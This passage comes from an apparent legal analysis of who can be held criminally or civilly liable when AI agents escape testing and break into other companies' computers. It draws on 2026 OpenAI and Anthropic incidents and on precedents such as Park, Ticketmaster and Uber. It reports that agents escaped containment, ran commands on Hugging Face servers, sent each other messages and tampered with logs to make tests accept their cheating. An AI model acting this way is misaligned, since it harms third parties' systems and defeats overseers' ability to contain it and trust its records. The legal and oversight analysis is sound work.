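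Other information may be in records that nobody has read. OpenAI's timeline, compiled after the incident, dates the first file that agents left on the package server to 20 April and the first message to 12 May. To find out what went wrong, the company used AI-assisted methods to search the records of millions of runs. Such records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs while attempting to make the test accept their cheating.

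Knowledge is further divided among specialist teams. OpenAI writes that recognising this kind of misbehaviour can require people from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training shapes a model's behaviour late in its development). It is now drawing up rules on which teams must join a response and who can stop a test. A claimant would want to use those rules to prove that responsibilities were unclear before, but federal courts usually exclude evidence of later improvements when it is offered to prove earlier fault. Employees could still testify about how the teams worked in June.

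Attorney-client privilege is another barrier to proving what a company knew. OpenAI's outside counsel took part in the response, along with experts retained to assist them, including the security company CrowdStrike. A court normally can't force a company to reveal confidential communications with its lawyers made to get legal advice, and this privilege can extend to experts who help the lawyers give that advice. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who understood the June alarm can't refuse to say so merely because she later told the company's lawyer. But investigators' notes on who knew what, which could be the most useful documents in the case, may stay secret.

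OpenAI's published material doesn't fill the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's technical report gives none of its employees' reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months. It wants to know, among other things, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The answers would show what staff could have discovered, but not necessarily whether they did.

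### Evidence that could bring it together

Approval records may be the best evidence to start with. Somebody decided to run the tests without filters, somebody advised against stopping them on 27 June, and somebody let them resume on 7 July. The risk record that Cohen and colleagues recommend would also list the containment measures relied on and the people who approved the decision. In the garden centre example, a manager who signed a form listing the outward link, the earlier escape and the disabled safeguards would know all three facts. A court could then attribute that manager's knowledge to the company under *New York Central*, without combining what different people knew.

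A regular count of incidents can have the same effect. An engineer who sees one escape may reasonably think it was a fluke, but a manager who reads a monthly total knows whether escapes are common. The total is evidence of knowledge only from the day somebody reads it, so a prosecutor would want the list of recipients as well as the figures.

Internal messages can show how people understood such information. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes part of a *New York Times* report about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the July attack. They worried that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. Executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

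This is the most damaging evidence so far about what the company knew. The warning reached top executives, so a court could find that OpenAI knew of a monitoring problem without combining scattered facts, and the warning might satisfy even the senior-officer rule. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicts that the report will be "Exhibit One" if victims sue. That is plausible for a civil case, but the report would help less with a hacking charge, because the published passage describes a warning about poor monitoring and gives no sign that the executives expected agents to enter another company's systems.

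Whistleblowers could explain decisions that the documents leave unclear. In the bank case, Wong's testimony mattered because it supplied the head teller's reason for not filing a report. The equivalent witness at OpenAI would be someone who heard why the responders let the test continue on 27 June. A jury would draw very different conclusions from "we thought it was harmless" than from "we can't accept the delay". State investigators may find such evidence first. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that others have asked it to preserve internal documents.

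### The incentive not to look

These rules can reward a company for knowing less. The main evidence against Anthropic came from its own search of old test runs, and without that search the victims might never have found out. Mukherjee and Chang cite work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on a possible remedy: making a company's liability depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. That would give companies a reason to look for problems.

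Staying ignorant is legally risky for a company, because a jury can treat its failure to respond to warnings as evidence of its state of mind. In the bank case, jurors could consider how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and reacted to new information, including information that arrived after the last withdrawal in the charges. On 7 August 1984, the bank learned that McDonough was under investigation and that his transactions were reportable. It still had about a week to report his 31 July withdrawal on time, but didn't. The First Circuit let the jury use this later inaction to judge whether the earlier failures to report were innocent mistakes. A jury could similarly consider how a developer responded after discovering its AI's first escape.

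Deliberately avoiding the facts can also amount to wilful blindness. But a company that merely neglects to look has more protection against a hacking charge than the bank had against its charges. The bank had a legal duty to file reports, and flagrant indifference to that duty could count as wilfulness. The CFAA does not require a company to monitor its own agents, so a court would have trouble treating the same indifference as intentional access. The company would have much less protection in a negligence suit.

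OpenAI's new procedures will make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know about a problem. CyberScoop reports that staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that work will pause automatically if they don't resolve it. If a test continues after an alert, a prosecutor can ask who decided the problem was resolved and what that person had read.

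## When can an executive be held personally liable?

An executive commits a crime under the CFAA only if she personally has the state of mind that the offence requires. *New York Central* attributes an employee's guilt to the company, but no rule attributes it to the employee's boss. This protects the leaders of an AI developer because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out, there may be nobody at the company, including the chief executive, who intends or foresees the harm an agent does. Food and drug law is much harsher on executives, but prosecutors can't easily apply its rules in a hacking case.

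### Taking part, ordering and helping

An executive who breaks into a computer is guilty of a crime even if she does it for her company's benefit. She is also guilty if she orders someone else to do it, because 18 U.S.C. 2(a) punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime as if they had committed it themselves. If a chief executive told an engineer to use an AI agent to break into a rival's network, and the engineer did so, both would be guilty.

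Helping is harder to prove, because a helper may know only part of the plan. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Rosemond v. United States* (Kagan, 2014). Justus Rosemond went to a park with two other people to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of the sellers and fled with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired several shots. Witnesses disagreed about who had fired. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he had helped commit the separate crime of using a gun in a drug deal.

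Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that a helper must do something to further the crime and must intend the whole crime. The help can be slight and can relate to only one part of it, so taking part in the drug sale was enough help. But to intend the whole crime, Rosemond had to know about the gun while he could still walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide the consequences of the error.

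An executive at an AI developer who approves a budget or allocates computers for a hacking test could be helping to commit a computer intrusion, but she must also intend the agent to enter someone else's computer. Suppose a test lead plans to have an agent break into a dental chain's patient records to see how it handles a real target, and his chief executive gives him extra computing time. She is guilty along with him if he told her the plan first, but not if she thought the target was a replica. If she learns the truth only after the agent has finished, she is not guilty of the break-in, though she may commit a separate crime by hiding it, as Uber's former security chief did after a breach.

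Part of Kagan's reasoning helps prosecutors. Rosemond argued that knowing about a gun is different from wanting someone to use it. Kagan answered that a helper who takes part with full knowledge has chosen the whole crime, whether he does so "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". An executive who knew that her staff were breaking into another company and kept supplying the computers they used could not defend herself by saying she disliked it. Kagan's answer weakens the argument that knowledge is not intent, at least for people who help others commit the offence.

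But an executive can be liable for helping with a crime only if someone else committed it, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic did. Kagan's test also requires an affirmative act, so an executive who merely failed to stop a test faces less risk than one who told staff to continue.

Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they must usually infer an executive's purpose from her conduct. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide by two WilmerHale lawyers, discusses the prosecution of FedEx. In 2014 the Justice Department charged the company, alleging that it shipped drugs for online pharmacies it knew were illegal, even after officials repeatedly warned it. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

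The other case concerned Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements. According to the indictment, its staff edited the advertisements to disguise what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty, and three others were convicted at trial. The guide concludes that knowing about a crime and not caring is generally not enough, and that prosecutors need evidence of deliberate assistance.

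The public evidence about OpenAI's executives is closer to the FedEx case than to Backpage. When two employees warned about poor monitoring, the executives reportedly put the release schedule first in their reply. The case would be much more like Backpage if the executives had told staff to keep the monitors off so that nobody could see where the agents went.

### Conspiracy

Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime and an intention that someone will carry it out. Prosecutors can use the charge against executives who plan an intrusion but leave the work to others, even if the break-in fails. A former Ticketmaster executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to enter a rival's computers. Agreeing to test agents on OpenAI's own practice targets is not agreeing to enter Hugging Face's computers, even if the test is run badly.

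A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people who can be guilty of it. Federal courts don't count an agreement between a suspect and an undercover officer, because the officer is only pretending to agree, and they would be even less likely to count an agreement with software. So the agents' messages to one another probably don't amount to a conspiracy, even though they look more like one than anything their human supervisors are known to have written.

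The Justice Department has also signalled caution about charging people who build technology. Just Security quotes Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's Criminal Division, as saying in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that developers of neutral tools generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was speaking mainly about cryptocurrency, but said that the law is the same for all technologies. His remarks are more reassuring for an engineer whose model a customer used for hacking than for the managers of OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI was using the agents itself.

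### Executives who failed to prevent an offence

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that an executive knew about the offence. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975), but the doctrine goes back to the Court's 1943 decision about Joseph Dotterweich, the president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, who received 60 days' probation and a $500 fine on each of three counts.

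The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. People cannot check the purity of their own medicine, so the Court accepted that Congress could place the risk on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". It left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees stand in that relation.

John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors found mouse droppings beside bales of food in the Baltimore warehouse, and a hole chewed in one bale. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. When inspectors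 returned in March, conditions had improved, but they found more contaminated food.

Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. His title alone was not enough. An executive can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. If he produces evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. The 1970 letter damaged Park's defence because it gave him reason to know that he could not rely on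 the people in charge of sanitation, who were largely the same at both warehouses.

An executive can go to prison under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella from eggs that officials traced to the company. Inspectors found live rodents and frogs in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers, but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

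Writing for the Eighth Circuit, Judge Murphy (2016) upheld the sentences in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*. She wrote that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, and that the evidence showed they had been negligent. Judge Gruender agreed with the result but wrote separately that *Park* requires negligence. Judge Beam dissented because he found no precedent for imprisoning executives without some proof of a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

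### Why the doctrine does not fit the CFAA

The doctrine works in food and drug cases because the basic offence requires no guilty mind. Shipping adulterated food is a misdemeanour even if nobody at the company knew about it. In 1948 the Senate voted to require wilfulness or gross negligence, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the change. For computer crime, by contrast, Congress strengthened the CFAA's intent requirement in 1986.

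A prosecutor could quote a passage in *Park* to argue that the doctrine applies to the CFAA, but the passage is weak support. It describes older cases in which courts convicted company officers of crimes that required awareness of wrongdoing. The Court went on to explain that a manager's failure to act was enough where the statute did not require such awareness.

Even if a court did apply the doctrine, it would only let the prosecutor convict an executive for failing to prevent the company's crime, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that crime. An AI agent's access to Hugging Face's servers violates the CFAA only if somebody intended the access, whereas rats in a food warehouse are a violation regardless of what anyone intended.

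Due process is another obstacle. Murphy accepted a conviction without a guilty mind partly because the penalty was small and a misdemeanour would not gravely damage the DeCosters' reputations. The basic CFAA access offence is also a misdemeanour and would pass that test, but the felony versions probably would not. Murphy contrasted the DeCosters' case with an earlier one in which another appeals court held that even a two-year felony penalty was not relatively small.

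Congress can extend the doctrine. The Clean Water Act expressly includes "any responsible corporate officer" among the persons it can punish. The CFAA's definition of "person" covers individuals, firms and other institutions but does not specifically mention officers.

Some writers think legislators should consider extending the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Mondaq's article on AI agents and criminal intent suggests that legislatures could apply it to companies' use of agents, but warns that due process limits imprisonment for other people's acts. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* in support of a new offence for companies, and accepts that no existing crime squarely fits OpenAI's intrusion. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would adopt stronger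 safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever a system they created committed a cyberattack. Such a rule would be harsher than *Park*, which lets an executive argue that she could not have prevented the violation.

If Congress extended the doctrine to intrusions by AI agents, facts like OpenAI's would make a strong case. The employees' email about poor monitoring would serve as notice to executives that their system was not working, as the FDA's 1970 letter did. An executive might reply that she was powerless because the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. The Supreme Court answered that kind of argument in a footnote about Park, saying that even if he could not fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still have been able to keep rodents out of 16 warehouses. Similarly, an AI executive can insist that somebody monitor the tests even if she can't read 70,000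 messages between agents herself.

### Suing an executive under the CFAA

A victim can sue an executive personally for directing her company's violation of the CFAA. The clearest example is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Vachani founded and ran Power, a website that brought together a user's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008, Power offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends, and it used participants' Facebook accounts to send invitations.

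Facebook demanded in writing that Power stop. Soon after the letter arrived, Vachani wrote that Power should prepare for a block and "turn this into a national battle that gets us huge attention". Facebook then blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the CFAA, but only from the time it received the letter.

The court also held Vachani personally liable. A company officer is generally liable for civil wrongs "which he authorizes or directs or in which he participates", even when acting for the company. Courts usually apply this rule to someone who was the "guiding spirit" or "central figure" behind the conduct. Vachani admitted that he had controlled Power's actions and that the promotion was his idea. The Ninth Circuit set aside the trial court's award of more than $3 million to Facebook and told that court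 to count only the damage done after the letter.

The rule on officers is less useful against the head of a large AI developer. Vachani knew that his company was using Facebook's computers and wanted it to continue, whereas an executive who only approved OpenAI's hacking tests did not direct the break-in. A claimant would also have to prove the company's intent, which the rule does not establish.

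An executive's position would change if a victim contacted her during an intrusion. If a hospital told a chief executive that her company's agent was inside its systems, and she told her staff to let the test finish, she would have knowingly authorised the access, much as Vachani did. The same rule that makes officers personally liable for civil wrongs they direct or take part in could also apply to negligence, where the claimant would have to prove carelessness instead of intent.

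### Shareholder claims over poor oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee the company. The leading case is *Caremark*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts the board to serious problems. They breach this duty if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings.

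The shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages normally go to the company, so Hugging Face could not recover its own losses this way. The shareholders must also prove bad faith, and carelessness isn't enough. The judge in *Caremark* called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in company law for a claimant to win on.

Courts do let some claims against directors proceed. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety, although food safety was essential to the company's only business. Containing the agents could be just as important to a company that tests AI agents' ability to hack.

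The duty also covers officers, as the Court of Chancery held in 2023 in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite's Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025) calls the ruling a landmark and argues that the separation between a company's responsibility and its executives' is eroding. An officer's duty generally extends only to her own area of work. A head of safety who is a company officer would have to watch for serious safety problems and report them upwards, but would not normally have to oversee the company's accounts.

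A failed lawsuit over the software company SolarWinds shows how much shareholders have to prove. Russian hackers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that went to as many as 18,000 customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack was discovered. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, and the trial judge thought that poor supervision of those committees was not bad faith. He also noted that the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any cybersecurity law.

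An OpenAI shareholder could point out that criminals attacked SolarWinds, whereas OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack in July 2026. The difference matters because *Caremark* duties are strongest where a company risks breaking the law itself. But without proof that anyone intended the intrusion, the shareholder might not be able to show that OpenAI had committed a computer crime. The employees' email would help show that executives had been warned. But the executives' reply suggests that they considered the warning and made a commercial decision, and Delaware courts are reluctant to call a bad commercial decision bad faith.

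The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a separate case against SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, over what the company had told investors about its security. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* discusses the case as an example of liability for misleading disclosures. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. An AI developer's head of safety could face a similar claim if she helped mislead investors about the company's safeguards, even if no agent escaped.

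### What would have to be proved about each person

A person's liability depends less on their job title than on what they decided and knew. The approval records that Cohen and colleagues recommend could protect an engineer who raised concerns and expose the manager who overruled her. In the table's scenario, an agent has escaped from a test and entered another company's computers. The column on the responsible corporate officer doctrine is based on a hypothetical federal offence of letting an agent break in, which would require no guilty mind.

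| Person | Crime under the existing CFAA | Responsible corporate officer doctrine, if Congress extended it | Civil claim under the CFAA | Delaware oversight duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | She ordered the intrusion, agreed to it, or helped staff whom she knew to be carrying it out | She had authority to require better containment or monitoring and did not use it | The company intentionally entered the computer, and she directed or authorised the entry | She made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or consciously ignored serious warnings |
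| Head of safety | She approved the test, or told staff to continue it, intending the agent to enter the other company's computers | She had power to stop the test or fix its safeguards, and not merely to give advice | She authorised the entry itself, and not merely a test that went wrong | She is a company officer and in bad faith ignored or failed to report serious safety warnings |
| Test lead | He chose a real target without permission, or knowingly directed the agent to continue inside one | He controlled the test conditions and could have prevented the escape | He directed the agent or his staff to enter the computer | Normally none, unless he is also a company officer |
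| Engineer | She launched the agent or kept it running, intending it to enter; a manager's order would be no defence | She had real authority to prevent the escape, which is unlikely for a junior employee | She personally took part in an intentional entry | Normally none |

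## Whom have prosecutors charged in comparable cases?

In comparable cases, prosecutors have mostly charged people for what they wrote or hid, and seldom for approving a risky design. The five cases below are useful comparisons for the 2026 intrusions because prosecutors could have charged the company, its staff or both.

| Case | Conduct | Outcome for the company | Outcome for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
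| Ticketmaster | Staff used a rival's passwords, 2013–15 | Deferred prosecution agreement and $10 million fine, 2020 | Two managers pleaded guilty |
| Uber's data breach | Uber hid a 2016 breach from a regulator | Non-prosecution agreement, 2022 | A jury convicted the security chief in 2022 |
| Uber's test car | A self-driving car killed a pedestrian, 2018 | No charge | The backup driver pleaded guilty, 2023 |
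| Cruise | The company filed a false report on a 2023 robotaxi accident | Deferred prosecution agreement and $500,000 fine, 2024 | No charges announced |
| Boeing | Employees misled a regulator about software in the 737 MAX | Deferred prosecution agreement, 2021; case dismissed in 2025 after a second agreement | A jury acquitted a senior pilot in 2022 |

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors charge a company but later drop the charges if it pays, admits the facts and reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges.

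### Ticketmaster's stolen passwords

Ticketmaster is the only company in the table that faced hacking charges. Its rival CrowdSurge sold advance concert tickets and gave artists a password-protected app, the Toolbox, that showed their sales in real time. Stephen Mead, a senior CrowdSurge manager, left in 2012 after promising to keep the company's information confidential. The next year he joined Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation.

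According to the Justice Department's *Ticketmaster Pays $10 Million Criminal Fine for Intrusions into Competitor's Computer Systems*, Mead emailed Toolbox usernames and passwords in January 2014 to two Ticketmaster executives, including Zeeshan Zaidi, the head of the Artist Services division. Mead encouraged them to "screen-grab the hell out of the system" but to be careful what they clicked on, so that CrowdSurge would not notice them "snooping around". Mead later logged in to a Toolbox at a company meeting in front of at least 14 employees. On another occasion, Zaidi explained that staff were "not supposed to tip anyone off" about how much they could see of CrowdSurge's business.

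The public record on OpenAI and Anthropic contains no evidence like these messages. The messages show that Zaidi knew his colleagues were inside a rival's systems, wanted them there and understood that the rival would object. A prosecutor could use them to prove intent and lack of authorization, and could attribute Zaidi's state of mind to Ticketmaster under *New York Central*.

Zaidi pleaded guilty in October 2019 to conspiring to commit computer intrusions and wire fraud. Ticketmaster settled in December 2020. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* lists five charges against the company, including intrusion for commercial advantage under (a)(2)(C) and intrusion to further a fraud under (a)(4). Ticketmaster agreed that its employees had entered protected computers illegally at least 20 times. A company can be fined up to $500,000 for each felony, so the maximum for 20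 violations is $10 million, the amount Ticketmaster paid.

A similar calculation for a developer would depend on how a court counted intrusions. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. If anyone had the necessary intent, a court could count that as one violation or as 41.

Part of the Ticketmaster case would be harder to prosecute today. Ticketmaster's staff also found CrowdSurge's unpublished ticket pages, which had no password, by working out that their web addresses were numbered in sequence. The agreement came five months before the Supreme Court adopted its "gates-up-or-down" test in *Van Buren*, and a defendant could now argue that these pages had no gate. Using the stolen Toolbox passwords would still be enough for a conviction.

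Ticketmaster said in a statement quoted by Law & Crime that it had fired both men in 2017 "after their conduct came to light" and that they had violated its policies. But before he was fired, Mead had used a stolen password in front of a roomful of colleagues, and the company had then promoted him and given him a raise. The Justice Department gave Ticketmaster only partial credit for cooperating, because the company had not disclosed some of the conduct until a civil lawsuit exposed it.

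Mead returned to Britain in 2019, and the authorities arrested him in Italy in 2024 and extradited him to the United States. He pleaded guilty and received a year's supervised release and an order to forfeit $67,970, according to the BBC's *Ex-Ticketmaster boss sentenced for hacking rival company CrowdSurge*. Zaidi had still not been sentenced about five years after his own plea. A senior Live Nation executive had asked Zaidi how Ticketmaster's product compared with the Toolbox, which led to Mead's demonstration. The Justice Department's announcement refers to the executive only as "Corporate Officer-1" and does not allege that the officer knew about the passwords.

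The criminal fine was also much smaller than the civil settlement. In 2018 Ticketmaster paid $110 million to the owners of Songkick, which had merged with CrowdSurge, to settle a lawsuit. The suit also accused Ticketmaster of using its market power to block competition.

### Uber's hidden breach

Joe Sullivan's case shows how an executive can commit a crime after a hack he had no part in. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company's data security because of a 2014 breach. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath. Ten days later he learned that hackers had got in again by much the same method and copied about 57 million user records.

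Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Sullivan helped draft the agreements, which falsely stated that the hackers had not taken any data. He also kept the breach from the lawyers dealing with the FTC. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan repeated the false claim about the data to him. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

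In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a felony one knows someone else committed. Prosecutors had dropped three wire fraud charges in July, as CS Hub's *IOTW* (2022) reported. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreements had retroactively authorized the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. Judge McKeown (2025) rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit in *USA v. Sullivan*. Under the CFAA, access must be authorized "at the moment of access", and a later contract cannot authorize it. She warned that the opposite rule would encourage hackers to steal data and then demand retroactive permission as part of the ransom.

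That reasoning would apply to a developer that reconciled with its victim, so even a formal settlement between OpenAI and Hugging Face could not retroactively authorize the July intrusion.

McKeown also upheld the obstruction conviction. Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC about the breach. But Uber did, and section 2(b), the rule on causing someone else to commit a crime, covers a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty. The court found no reasonable possibility that the jury had convicted Sullivan without also finding that he had wilfully caused Uber to break its duty. The Justice Department was still defending the conviction in May 2026, in Sauer, Duva and Laing's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026). On 29 June the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026).

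An AI executive who hid an agent's break-in would not necessarily be guilty of the same crimes. Misprision requires that someone else has committed a felony, so if nobody intended the intrusion, there may be no felony to conceal. Obstruction does not depend on an earlier crime, but the form used against Sullivan requires that the defendant know of a proceeding already pending before a federal agency. OpenAI reportedly kept quiet for weeks about its agents' use of the German wiki. Such silence carries much more legal risk once a federal agency has opened an investigation and asked about such incidents.

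Prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber itself. According to the Justice Department's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*, the company admitted responsibility for its employees' concealment of the breach. Prosecutors made the agreement partly because Uber's new leaders had promptly investigated and disclosed the breach and because the company was cooperating fully, including in the case against Sullivan. Uber had also paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia and accepted 20 years of obligations to the FTC.

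Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, although Sullivan had told him that the hackers had signed. At the sentencing hearing, Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not been charged, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. The prosecutor declined to answer. Dozens of security chiefs had argued that Kalanick and an in-house lawyer had made Sullivan a scapegoat. Orrick thought many of them misunderstood the case, because the jury had convicted Sullivan for concealment, not for a difficult security decision. Both complaints may be right. Sullivan's own words and lies were strong evidence against him, but they do not explain why prosecutors charged nobody above him over the same cover-up.

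### Two accidents with self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel as the backup driver. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, explains that the car detected Herzberg but neither stopped nor warned Vasquez.

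Uber's engineers had contributed to this by disabling the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. Fortune (2019) reported that they did so to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" and relied on the operator to step in. Like OpenAI when it ran its tests without filters or monitoring, Uber deliberately removed a safeguard during testing and was left dependent on whatever protection remained.

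The local prosecutor had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the decision about charges went to another county. On 4 March 2019 its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that after a "very thorough review" of the evidence she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no further explanation. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's inattention was the main cause of the crash, and it also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks poorly and supervising its operators badly. Fox News linked Polk's decision to the finding about Vasquez, but the board adopted that finding eight months after her letter.

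In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). A television programme was playing on her phone during the drive, but her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging app and argued that Uber should share the blame. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

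Vasquez's case is an exception to the pattern, because nobody accused her of lying or hiding anything. Prosecutors could charge her because someone had died, and Arizona, like other states, punishes some deaths caused by gross carelessness. The CFAA has no equivalent offense. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died, state prosecutors might be able to charge a developer's employee with a form of homicide without proving that anyone intended the agent to enter the hospital's computers.

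The case is also a warning to junior staff. Vasquez made the last decision before the crash, and that decision was easy to describe to a jury, even though she hadn't designed the car or disabled its brakes. At an AI company, her nearest equivalent would be an on-call engineer who sees an alarm and lets a test continue.

Prosecutors charged Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, over what it told a regulator about a crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging.

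In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors did not charge Cruise for designing a car that dragged an injured woman.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met federal regulators the day after the accident. Their knowledge alone does not show which of them chose to leave it out of a report. The firm blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other senior managers, but prosecutors announced no charges against any of them.

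### Boeing and Mark Forkner

Boeing's 737 MAX is the closest comparison for a complicated engineering failure. The aircraft had a flight control program, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, bad data from a single sensor set off the program on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not with an offense concerning the sensor or the program's design. Boeing had expanded MCAS so that it could operate at much lower speeds, and two of the company's technical pilots hid this from the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots needed. In January 2021 Boeing admitted this and entered a deferred prosecution agreement worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines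 and $243.6 million of it a criminal fine. The agreement stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

Prosecutors charged one of those pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. Their best evidence was a message he had sent a colleague in November 2016, after MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a flight simulator: "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he knew the truth from then on and kept it from the FAA. His lawyers answered that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS, that he had been describing a problem with the simulator, and that the company and the government were making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

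The word "unknowingly" helped the defence, because passing on false information is not fraud if the person believes it. A similar problem could arise in a case against an AI engineer who wrote after an incident, "we basically let them out". A prosecutor would read this as an admission, but she may have understood what went wrong only after the incident.

Forkner's acquittal also shows that a company's settlement is weak evidence against its employees. Boeing admitted that its pilots had deceived the FAA, but it had good reasons to settle: a trial would have been expensive, and a conviction could have threatened its government contracts. Forkner risked prison and had no similar incentive to accept the government's account, so he went to trial.

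In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had not improved compliance as its agreement required, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge rejected the plea deal, and in 2025 the two sides replaced it with a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion. The judge reluctantly dismissed the charge that November.

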